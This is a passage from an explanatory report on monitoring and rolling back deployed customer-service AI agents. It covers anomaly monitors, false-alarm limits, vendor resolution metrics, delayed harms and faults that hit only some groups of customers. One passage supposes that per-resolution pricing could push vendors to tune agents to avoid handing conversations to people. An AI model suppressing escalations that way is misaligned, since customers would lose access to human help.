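An anomaly monitor learns what is normal from one model. A replacement model may write longer replies or call tools in a different order without being any worse, but the monitor will treat those differences as signs of failure. Dubey trained a monitor on an agent running Qwen 2.5 and applied it to one running Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor scored 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and flagged 75% of healthy runs. It scored 0.89 after recalibration on the Llama agent's runs. A firm that uses an old monitor to judge a canary release of a new model could therefore withdraw a sound version.

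Statistical guarantees do not remove this problem. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) and *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describe ways to turn a judge's scores into alarms with a limit on the false-alarm rate. Both methods need labelled runs that resemble live traffic, and a new model can change that traffic.

Sadhuka and colleagues' method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) labelled successful runs, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a false-alarm limit of 5% requires 59 runs, a limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. In the billing example, 30,000 runs is a month of canary traffic, and somebody would have to label all of it. The method would also need recalibration if the judge's model changed, even if the agent stayed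 the same.

Dubey's deterministic rules needed no adjustment for Llama. They flagged all 110 failed runs and none of the 10 successful ones, though few firms would deploy an agent that failed 110 of 120 tasks. Such rules need updating when a tool or a business policy changes.

### Which checks can act alone

Dip and colleagues let a check withhold a result only if the check is exact, meaning that a correct tool could never fail it. Checks learned from past data can only trigger a warning. The same division suits a billing agent. A recomputed total, a rule requiring certain tool calls or a limit on the age of a balance can block a reply without human review, once the firm has tested the check on past conversations.

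Dubey had the agent retry failed runs from the last step at which it had gathered facts, and told it which check had failed but not the right answer. This fixed 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

If blocked replies rise only in the new version, the firm can roll it back automatically. If they rise in both versions, a shared tool is the likely cause, and the firm should remove it or pause the agent.

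LLM judges and anomaly monitors should only alert a person, not trigger a rollback, unless the firm has measured a much lower false-alarm rate on its own labelled conversations. At full traffic, a judge with Dubey's error rates would raise about 1,240 flags a day, about 1,020 of them wrong. Staff could read a sample of those flags and a random sample of the conversations the judge passed. The firm should recalibrate an anomaly monitor for a new model before letting the monitor alert anyone about that model.

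## Handoffs, containment rates and complaints

When a check blocks a doubtful reply, the agent often has to pass the conversation to a person. A firm that starts rejecting out-of-date balances will see its escalation rate rise, even though customers get fewer wrong figures. Support teams usually read that rate alongside three others. The last column gives invented figures for a normal day at the billing agent.

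| Measure | Formula | Normal day |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Conversations passed to a person ÷ all conversations | 6,000 ÷ 20,000 = 30% |
| Containment rate | Conversations that end without reaching a person ÷ all conversations | 14,000 ÷ 20,000 = 70% |
| Confirmed resolution rate | Conversations in which the customer says the answer helped ÷ all conversations | 3,000 ÷ 20,000 = 15% |
| Assumed resolution rate | Conversations in which the customer gets an answer and leaves without confirming it or asking for more help ÷ all conversations | 11,000 ÷ 20,000 = 55% |

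Escalation and containment rates normally add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. The exception is a customer who gives up while waiting for a person, because a firm could count that conversation as escalated, contained or both. Here every contained conversation includes an answer. If some customers left before getting one, their conversations would be contained but not resolved.

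Of the four measures, only confirmed resolution relies on the customer's own judgment, and the customer can be wrong. If the agent reports an outdated balance of $80 to someone who has already paid it, that customer may well type "thanks" and then pay again.

### What vendors bill as a resolution

Several vendors charge per resolution for their support agents, so they need a definition of a resolution that software can apply. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin, and counts both confirmed and assumed ones. When a firm runs Fin on a help desk other than Intercom's, Intercom assumes a resolution if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer. HubSpot counts a resolution only if its agent shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, and there was no qualifying handoff to a person within 72 hours of the customer's last message.

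Other vendors add an assessment by a language model. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a model that assesses whether the agent solved the request, up to 72 hours after the conversation starts or goes quiet. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handoff and approval by a language model judge.

If a billing customer gets a useless answer, gives up and closes the chat, Intercom confirms it would bill for the conversation unless Fin detected the frustration and escalated first. HubSpot's definition would also count the conversation as resolved if the answer included a help article. Zendesk and Atlassian would count it only if the judge wrongly rated the answer as good. A judge given only the text is unlikely to catch the stale $80 balance, so all four vendors could count the conversation containing that error as resolved.

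If a firm sets up a procedure that ends by passing the customer to staff, Intercom bills the completed procedure as a successful outcome, even though the conversation also appears as an escalation on the firm's chart.

Charging by resolution also gives a vendor a financial reason to prefer fewer handoffs. In April 2026, HubSpot moved from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. It used to earn the same amount whether or not a person took over, and now it earns nothing if one does. This doesn't show that any vendor has tuned its agent to reduce handoffs, but a firm should still avoid using the vendor's count as its only rollback signal.

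Vendors can also redefine a metric that a firm's triggers depend on. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) divides automated resolutions into "verified" ones, which passed the check for a complete and satisfactory outcome, and "contained" ones, which the agent handled with no human involvement or follow-up. Until 18 May 2026, the automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions. It now includes both, though Zendesk still bills only for verified ones.

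If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified, 200 contained, 300 escalated and 100 only small talk, the old formula gives 40% and the new one 60%, with no change in the agent. A trigger that pauses the agent when the rate falls below 35% used to require a drop of more than five points and now requires one of more than 25. The team might not notice, because Zendesk is also recalculating up to two years of past results, which removes the jump from the chart.

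### Why escalations rise

Two new versions of the billing agent could each raise escalations from 30% to 36%, or from 300 to 360 a day in the canary release, for different reasons. The first might send badly formatted account numbers to the lookup tool, so that bill lookups fail and customers ask for a person. The second might follow a new instruction to hand over any disputed charge above $200. Rolling back the first version would help customers, but rolling back the second would return the riskiest disputes to an agent that the firm had decided should not handle them.

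Both versions have the same escalation rate, but for different reasons. If the agent records why it made each handoff, its records will show more tool failures and more requests for a person under the first version, and more large disputes under the second. The firm can then roll back automatically when handoffs after tool failures rise, and ask a person to look into other increases.

Staff can read a sample of the extra disputes to check whether the caution is justified. If staff nearly always decide as the agent would have, the $200 limit is probably too low. If they often decide differently, the higher escalation rate is an improvement.

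### Higher containment with fewer solved problems

A fall in escalations also needs investigation. Suppose another new version is slower to offer customers a person and gives shorter answers that leave out steps some of them need. Containment rises from 70% to 78%. The table is based on three assumptions: staff solve 90% of the problems they receive, 60% of customers who leave with an unsolved problem contact the firm again within seven days, and 5% of those whose problem the agent solved also do so, usually about something else.

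| Per 1,000 conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 700 | 780 |
| Solved by the agent | 600 | 560 |
| Contained but unsolved | 100 | 220 |
| Passed to staff | 300 | 220 |
| Solved by staff | 270 | 198 |
| Total solved | 870 | 758 |
| Contained customers who return within seven days | 90 (12.9%) | 160 (20.5%) |

The new version solves 112 fewer problems per 1,000 conversations, yet its containment rate is eight points better. Its assumed resolutions also rise, from 700 to 780, and the firm would pay $0.99 for each. Intercom cancels the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but even if every returning customer did this, the new version would still have 620 billable resolutions, compared with 610 for the old one. Many customers with unsolved problems never come back, and the vendor counts them as successes.

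The repeat-contact rate reveals the problem because it uses what customers do after the conversation ends. The firm takes the contained conversations from a given day and works out what share of those customers contacted it again within seven days. It needs to get three details right:

- It should match customers by account, across chat, email and telephone. Zendesk treats one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions, so a customer who gives up on the chat and telephones instead does not show up as a return.
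- It should assign each return to the version that handled the first conversation, even if the other version or a member of staff handles the second.
- It should compare only conversations that are at least seven days old. Three days into a canary release, the new version's customers have had at most three days to come back, so an early comparison with the old version's full-week rate makes the new version look better than it is.

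One day of canary traffic is enough to show a difference as large as the one in the table, but the team has to wait a week for the result. By then, the new version has left about 780 more problems unsolved than the old one would have, or about 15,700 more if the firm had released it to everyone. A team that sees containment rise sharply should therefore keep the new version at 5% of traffic until it has counted the first week's repeat contacts. Repeat contact also misses customers who give up on the firm altogether, a loss that may take weeks to show.

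### California's 15-minute rule

Containment can also rise because the firm hides the option to speak to a person. California's AB 1609 will restrict this from 1 January 2027, as described in PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the full text.

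During regular business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for a person through a common command, a menu choice or a spoken request. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day. After that, they must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, among others. According to GovTech, the bill originally allowed five minutes, and lobbyists at one point asked for an hour.

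A business satisfies the good-faith requirement by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so one 20-minute wait would not necessarily break the law, even though it exceeds the 15 minutes specified. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

The law could raise escalation rates even if no agent changes. Suppose a quarter of the billing agent's conversations come from California, and the easier route to a person raises the escalation rate there from 30% to 40%. Staff would receive 500 more conversations a day, and the overall rate would rise to 32.5%. A hard threshold of 32% would then pause the agent in January although nothing is wrong with it. The firm can avoid this by comparing the old and new versions over the same days, and by setting a separate baseline for California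 once it has a few weeks of data.

The law also makes a pause riskier. If the firm pauses the agent, about 5,000 Californian conversations a day go to staff, and the queue could easily exceed 15 minutes. The statute excuses delays caused by unforeseen circumstances beyond the firm's reasonable control, but a prosecutor might not accept that the firm's own faulty release qualifies. Rolling back to a sound earlier version avoids the queue.

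### Complaints as a signal

Complaints can reveal faults the firm never thought to measure, but customers who complain are not a random sample. If the billing agent overcharges one customer by $80 and refunds another $80 too much, the firm will probably hear only from the first. Customers also have to notice the error and believe complaining is worth the effort.

The number of complaints depends on publicity as well as on faults. Suppose the billing firm normally gets five complaints per 1,000 conversations, or 100 a day, and a news story about wrong bills triples that to 300. A trigger set at 200 complaints a day would fire even if the agent had not changed. Customers do not know which version they spoke to, so the story should raise complaints roughly equally for the old and new versions, to 15 per 1,000 conversations each. If the new version gets 30 and the old one 15, the new version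 is probably at fault.

The firm should count each complaint under the day of the conversation that caused it, because customers may not discover a mistake until their next bill. It also needs more than a day of canary data, because a sound version that averages five complaints a day will get ten or more on about one day in 30 by chance.

Sorting complaints by topic makes a small problem easier to see. A language model can convert each complaint into a list of numbers, with similar lists for complaints that have similar meanings, and software can then group them. Ten extra complaints about double payments would hardly change a total of 100, but they would stand out if that topic normally had two. Topics describe symptoms, and one fault can produce several, so also grouping the complaints by agent version, feature and start date can help to find the cause.

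### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the agent and which features they relied on. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the models.

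| Change | Dates | Affected use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions on the default setting, with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 | Agent seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after an hour idle, with the same models | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

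The first change was a response to complaints. In February, Anthropic had set Opus 4.6 to high reasoning effort, and some users reported that it thought so long the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default. Other users then complained about quality. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so it eventually reversed the change. A firm that acts on complaints alone can go back and forth like this, because it hears from people who dislike the current setting but not from those who would dislike the alternative.

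The second change was meant to make resuming an idle session cheaper and faster. Anthropic stores recent conversations in a cache so the model does not have to process them again at each step, and the stored copy expires after a period of inactivity. Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software also deleted it at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

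Each deletion also left the conversation different from the stored copy, so the model had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints from users whose usage limits were running out too quickly. Grouping complaints by topic would have separated those about forgetfulness from those about usage limits, though both came from the same bug.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test without an hour's break would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

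The third change was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. A drop that size is hard to detect in a small test. A model that normally solves 300 of 500 tasks would solve nine fewer if the 3% is relative, or 15 fewer if it is in percentage points, and either difference could be due to chance.

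Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. When it restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, the deletion bug was still active, so anyone who expected complaints to stop that day could have concluded that the rollback had failed.

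Willison (2026), an outside developer, wrote in *24th April 2026* that the complaints proved to be "grounded in real problems". Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. But the case is well known because the complaints were right, so it cannot show how often a surge of complaints points to a real regression. Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers, who can describe a software fault far more precisely than most billing customers.

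Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality.

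## Harms that appear weeks after the fault

Many complaints reach a firm within days, but some of the most serious effects of a faulty agent take weeks or months to appear. If the billing agent refunds the wrong customer, the mistake may go unnoticed until an auditor checks the payment. If it fails to process a cancellation, the customer may find out from a later card statement.

The best data on delay come from disputed card charges, known as chargebacks. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports when chargebacks on payments from April and May 2026 reached Ant International, a payments company. About 64% arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60 and 94% within 90. These percentages include only chargebacks recorded by late October, so the true delays would be slightly longer if more arrived after that.

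Card networks' rules can delay disputes further. Under changes announced in Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* (2021), a customer's bank generally had to wait 15 days after a cancellation before disputing a charge for the cancelled service. If a merchant went bankrupt before delivering, the bank had 120 days from the expected delivery date to dispute the charge, up to a maximum of 540 days from the transaction.

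A business often can't see that it has lost a customer until the renewal date. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts noted that a typical experiment has trouble measuring retention when customers decide whether to renew at fixed intervals, such as every 30 days.

Complaints and legal claims have no standard delay after a fault. The last two rows of the table come from one case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

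| Outcome | What the firm waits for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | The customer finds that the problem remains | Up to 7 days in the billing example |
| Refund reversed on audit | The next audit | Up to a month if audits are monthly |
| Disputed charge | The customer notices and the bank acts | 64% within 30 days, 95% within 92 |
| Cancellation | The next renewal date | Up to 30 days with monthly renewal |
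| Upheld complaint | Staff investigate and accept the complaint | 83 days in one case |
| Legal claim | A court or tribunal decides | 460 days in the same case |

### What each day of delay costs

The number of people affected is roughly the extra errors per day multiplied by the days until the signal arrives. This assumes each error affects a different customer and the firm acts at once.

| Days until the signal | Canary release (20 extra errors a day) | Full traffic (400 extra errors a day) |
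|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 7 | 140 | 2,800 |
| 45 | 900 | 18,000 |
| 92 | 1,840 | 36,800 |

For slow signals, rollback speed hardly matters compared with detection speed. At full traffic, cutting the rollback time from an hour to five minutes prevents about 15 serious errors, while detecting the fault one day sooner prevents 400. Wu reported silent failures that lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and found that detecting them took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them.

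Disputes also build up gradually. Suppose the billing service normally causes 20 a day, and the fault will eventually double that. If disputes follow Ant International's curve and arrive evenly within each month, the firm receives about 10 more than the usual 140 in the first week, a difference that chance often produces. In the second week it receives about 31 more than usual, which is less likely to be chance. After 30 days it has received about 790 disputes instead of the usual 600, a rise of about a third, although the true rate has doubled.

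The firm can correct for this if it dates disputes by the original conversation, as with complaints. After 30 days, conversations have produced about 64% of their eventual disputes, so the firm can estimate the final total by dividing the count at that point by 0.64. The estimate will be wrong if the new fault leads customers to dispute charges sooner or later than usual.

### From chatbot answer to tribunal decision

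Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on the day their grandmother died.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | 0 | The chatbot says Moffatt can claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt books a flight. |
| 16 November 2022 | 5 | Moffatt books the return flight, relying on the same answer. |
| 17 November 2022 | 6 | Moffatt first applies for the reduced fare. |
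| 5 February 2023 | 86 | Moffatt emails a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. |
| 8 February 2023 | 89 | An employee admits that the chatbot used "misleading words" and says the airline has noted the issue so it can update the chatbot. |
| 14 February 2024 | 460 | The tribunal orders Air Canada to pay $812.02. |

The airline had a possible signal on day 6, when Moffatt, a customer, applied for a discount that its policy did not allow. If staff had asked why Moffatt expected it, they might have found the fault within a week. An agent making 400 extra errors a day, as the billing agent did, would have made 33,200 more in the 83 days between the application and the admission.

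The wrong answer could also have delayed complaints, because other customers who believed they had 90 days to apply could have waited almost three months before contacting the airline. A trigger based on the tribunal's decision would have taken another year to fire.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The fault may also have lasted longer than the case shows, because the chatbot could have been giving the same answer before Moffatt asked.

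### Detection delays in other AI systems

The median time to detection was 72 hours across the 36 public incidents Bajaj examined. It was 2 hours for infrastructure failures, 120 hours for changes in a model's behaviour, and 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the evaluation itself. In one case from March 2023, developers reported changes in GPT-4 on forums about a week after the changes began.

These figures are only a rough guide, because they conflict with Bajaj's definition of a silent incident as one that people discover weeks to months later. More than half of the 36 incidents were silent, so the median delay cannot be three days. Either some of the reported delays are too short or some incidents counted as silent do not meet the definition.

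### Early proxies

A firm can try to predict a late outcome from something it can measure sooner, called an early proxy. The billing firm might use repeat contacts within seven days to predict disputes. It could also combine several early measurements into one prediction, called a surrogate index.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this method. Surrogacy means that once the firm knows the early measurements, knowing which version a customer used does not help it predict the late outcome. Comparability means the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the new test as in the data used to build the prediction.

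A new version of the billing agent could make either assumption false. If it refunds customers who are not owed money, repeat contacts stay normal while the audit losses grow. If it tells customers to allow ten working days for a correction, many will return after the seven-day window closes, so repeat contacts fall even if just as many customers eventually dispute their bills.

Early results often lead to the right decision. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 Netflix experiments, the decision the company would have made after two weeks matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more, shorter tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

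A proxy's overall accuracy is weaker evidence when the proxy is used as a rollback trigger. If only 5 in 100 versions are harmful, a proxy that approves every version will be right 95% of the time and catch none of the harmful ones. Later improvements to a billing agent also do not compensate the customers it has already overcharged, whereas a streaming service can make up for one poor decision with several good ones.

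The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' paper thought early effects rarely reverse, except after changes to content quality or pricing. When the search engine Bing deliberately made its results worse, users first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some quality rules for one group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A billing team that counted extra messages as a sign of interest could similarly mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

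Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested early monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in the outcomes. The monitoring detected every simulated shift in the incoming data but missed the faults in which the data looked the same and the outcomes had changed. A billing firm that monitored only the mix of customers' questions would miss a fault in the agent's answers for the same reason.

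The firm therefore has to check each proxy against the late outcome. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that this requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few are valuable. But firms usually stop obviously bad changes early, so they collect less long-term evidence about the harmful versions that a rollback trigger has to detect.

### Auditing a random sample at once

A firm can shorten the wait by having staff check a random sample of conversations against payment records on the same day. Suppose they check 200 of the billing agent's 20,000 daily conversations. Over three days they would expect 12 serious errors in a sound version and 24 in the faulty one. A limit of 20 would catch the faulty version about four times in five and wrongly flag a sound one about once in 50. The fault would cause about 1,200 extra errors in those three days, compared with 18,000 if the firm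 waited 45 days.

Audits on this scale are possible but take a lot of staff time. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a live support agent whose reviewers checked 13,615 consultations over 19 days, or about 717 a day, and recorded errors in 12%. If each check took six minutes, 200 checks a day would take 20 hours.

Most of those errors may have been minor. A separate assessment of 722 conversation segments found critical errors in 0.7% of them (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). A sample of that size can show that critical errors are uncommon, but a doubling of their rate could easily go undetected.

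Very rare faults are even harder to find. If a fault affects two conversations a day, a 1% sample will include an affected conversation about once every 50 days. The Air Canada fault would have been easier to find because the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. A reviewer who followed the link could have caught the mistake on the first day.

### Keeping some customers on the old version

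A long-running comparison group lets a firm measure late outcomes directly. After releasing the new version, the billing firm might keep 5% of customers on the old one for 45 days and compare disputes, cancellations and reversed refunds between the two groups. Each customer has to stay on the same version throughout, or the firm cannot tell which version led to a cancellation.

This group helps the firm measure harm but does little to prevent it. The other 95% of customers still use the faulty version, so the fault causes 17,100 extra errors in 45 days instead of 18,000.

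The group may also be too small to reveal a modest rise in disputes. At the normal rate it produces one dispute a day, and only about 20 of the 45 will have arrived by the end of the period. If the fault had doubled disputes, the same number of customers on the new version would have produced about 40, and the firm could probably detect the difference. If the fault had raised disputes by only a fifth, they would have produced about 24, a difference that chance could easily explain.

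Even large firms have this problem. Han and colleagues compared Ant International's new fraud-detection model with its old one over 66 days of payments to smaller merchants. The new model reduced chargebacks by an estimated 28%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 11% to 42%.

Keeping two versions running also takes engineering time, and customers on the old version miss any improvements. If the firm keeps updating the new version, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates. Freezing the new version for 45 days would give a clearer result but delay fixes.

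### Expanding traffic more slowly

Slower expansion reduces the number of people a fault can affect before anyone discovers it. Suppose the billing firm gives the new version 5% of traffic for 7 days, 20% for the next 14 and 50% for the next 24. If the signal arrives on day 45, the fault will have caused 140 + 1,120 + 4,800 = 6,060 extra errors, about a third of the number it would have caused at full traffic.

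But slow expansion delays the benefits of a good version. If the new version would have halved the old error rate, this schedule would leave customers with about 6,000 serious errors that an immediate release would have prevented. Slow expansion is therefore easier to justify for a change to the refund tool than for a fix for a known billing mistake. It also conflicts with frequent releases, because a firm that releases a new version every week and tests each for 45 days will have six or seven in service at once.

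### Tracing a late signal to one release

Suppose the firm instead replaces the whole agent every week, and disputes rise noticeably on day 45. By then it may have released seven versions. If disputes follow Ant International's curve, 95% of those arriving on a normal day come from conversations in the previous 92 days, which span about 13 weekly releases.

Rolling back only the latest release will not help if the fault began in an earlier one. Going back seven weeks may remove the fault, but also every useful fix since then. The old version may also be incompatible with the current billing database.

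The firm can narrow the search by recording the agent version with every conversation and copying it to the record of any later refund, complaint or dispute. It can then compare the versions' dispute rates over the same number of days after each conversation. If the rate rises with the third version and stays high in all the later ones, the third release is the most likely source.

This works less well when several changes affect different customers, as in Anthropic's Claude Code case, or when the changes interact. Anthropic's instruction to write less harmed code quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing each change alone might not have revealed the problem.

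Anthropic also used its automated code reviewer to re-examine the changes that introduced the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. A billing firm could re-examine its recent releases in the same way, starting with those that changed refunds or account lookups. If the disputes are mainly about refunds, it can remove the refund tool from every version while it looks for the cause.

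## Faults confined to one group of customers

A fault that harms only some customers may hardly show in the total, however long the firm waits. Suppose 4% of the billing agent's customers write in Spanish. A new version contains a badly translated instruction, which raises their serious-error rate from 2% to 12% and leaves everyone else's at 2%. At full traffic, the daily figures are:

| | Conversations | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
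|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 800 | 16 | 96 |
| All others | 19,200 | 384 | 384 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 (2.0%) | 480 (2.4%) |

A group moves the average by its share of traffic times its own change, so a 10-point change in Spanish conversations, which are 4% of traffic, moves the average by 0.4 points. A trigger set at twice the normal error rate would not fire until more than 52% of Spanish conversations contained a serious error. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) calls this a systematic bias, because averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and hide rare, severe failures.

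Callers to Washington state's Department of Licensing who chose Spanish heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent (Attanasio, *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English*, 2026). Carrillo-Casas, in *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* (2026), traces the fault back to at least 29 July 2025, when a resident, Maya Edwards, posted a video of her call. Few people watched it. She called again in February 2026, heard the same voice and reposted the video, which drew more than 1.8 million views. The department then added a notice to the line, in English, that some language services were not working.

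The department attributed the fault to a configuration change its own staff had made. The line was a phone menu, not an agent, but the same thing could happen to an agent. A monitor that checked only that calls connected and a voice answered would have shown nothing wrong for seven months. The callers who spoke the least English were also the least able to complain. A weekly test call in each language, with a speaker of that language listening, would have caught the fault. Such a test works no matter how few real callers there are.

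### When the mix of customers changes

The overall error rate can also change when no group's error rate has changed. Suppose 80% of billing conversations are balance questions, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are disputes, with an error rate of 6%. The overall rate is 2%. If the firm raises its prices and disputes grow to 40% of conversations, the overall rate becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%. A hard threshold of 2.5% then fires, although the agent handles both kinds of conversation as well as before.

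A change in the mix of conversations can also hide a regression. If a new version raises error rates by a quarter, to 1.25% for ordinary conversations and 7.5% for disputes, while disputes fall to 10% of conversations, the overall rate drops to about 1.9%.

The firm can correct for this by weighting each group's current error rate by the group's usual share of traffic. The corrected rate is 2% after the price rise and 2.5% for the worse version. A canary release largely avoids the problem if the firm assigns customers to versions at random, but not if it tries the new version on web chat first and compares it with an old version that also answers the telephone.

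### How uneven agents are

Agents serve some groups worse than others even without a new fault, so each group needs its own baseline. *LoWAgent* (2026) tests agents that use websites, in English and four other languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 85.3% of the English tasks, and the newer GPT-6 Luna completed 83.6%. The rate fell more in Urdu, from 76.0% to 68.0%, and in Bengali, from 78.0% to 72.4%. A firm that tested the upgrade only in English would have missed these larger declines.

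In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents tasks such as handling email and calendars in English and ten other languages. Every agent did worse in the other languages, by 8.8 to 18.4 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to mistakes in translating the tasks and 10% to the scoring. A firm that translates its English test cases can expect similar errors, and should have a native speaker check the translations before it blames the agent.

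For voice agents, the identity check at the start of a call is a common weak point. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,500 simulated customer-service calls in six languages. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The agents found the customer's record by exact lookup in 81% to 85% of English calls but only 26% to 56% of Korean calls, often because they swapped family and given names.

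A caller's accent can affect how often an agent completes a task, even within one language. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) changed only the caller's accent in simulated English retail calls. Completion fell from 48% to 30% with xAI's model and from 71% to 60% with OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% with Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices, so these figures are a rough guide. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that email agents did worse when written requests used the grammar of various English dialects, though the test deliberately created a worst case by using as many dialect features as possible.

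Cost signals also vary by language. *BabelArena* (2026), which covers 23 languages, found that agents used up to about twice as much input text for the same tasks in languages with little training data. If every step used twice as much input as in English, the 50-cent cap that stops an English billing conversation before its twelfth step would stop the same conversation in one of those languages before its ninth. The cap would then cut off some customers because of their language, even though the agent was not stuck in a loop.

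### Choosing the groups

A useful group is one that a single fault could plausibly hit alone.

| Grouping | A fault that could affect one group | How the firm knows the group |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A mistranslated instruction | The conversation itself |
| Product | A missing price list for a new tariff | The account record |
| Channel | Speech recognition garbles account numbers | The system's logs |
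| Account type | The lookup tool returns one line of a ten-line business account | The account record |
| Accessibility needs | Replies contain tables that a screen reader cannot follow | Only if the customer has said so |

These groups come from guesses about what might go wrong. To find others, the firm can use software to cluster failed conversations by meaning, as with complaints. The team should compare each cluster's share of failures with its share of all conversations, because a topic that accounts for 30% of failures is unremarkable if it also accounts for 30% of conversations. It should then test any suspected group on new conversations, since a search through enough failures will turn up something that looks odd. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which presents a method for finding subgroups where a model has got worse, recommends that experts in the field decide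 how large a group and how large a drop in performance should count.

Grouping customers by one attribute at a time can hide worse results for people with a particular combination of attributes. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) rated how helpful speech models' replies were to speakers with different accents. Women with Eastern European accents received the lowest average score, 3.15, compared with 3.62 for the best-served group, women with southern British accents. The gap between men and women was about twice as large for Eastern European accents as for any other. But even five languages, three channels and four products make 60 combinations, many with very few customers.

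### Attributes the firm does not record

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had real people complete retail support tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with American participants. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure rests on only 22 people. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

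The researchers could see the difference because participants had reported their dialect. A shop serving the same people would normally have seen only the 45.2%, so it could not tell whether a new version had widened the gap or a fix had closed it. Sometimes the law makes it harder to use data about customer groups. The European Union, for example, restricts the processing of data about ethnicity and health.

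Guessing the attribute from a name or address is intrusive, and wrong guesses make the fault look smaller. Suppose the true error rate is 12% for the group and 2% for everyone else. If only 60% of the customers the firm assigns to the group belong there, the group's measured error rate is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8%. A better option is to pay volunteers from the group to try both versions. Simulated customers are cheaper, but Seshadri and colleagues found them least reliable for the groups a firm would most need to test. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

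### Small groups and many tests

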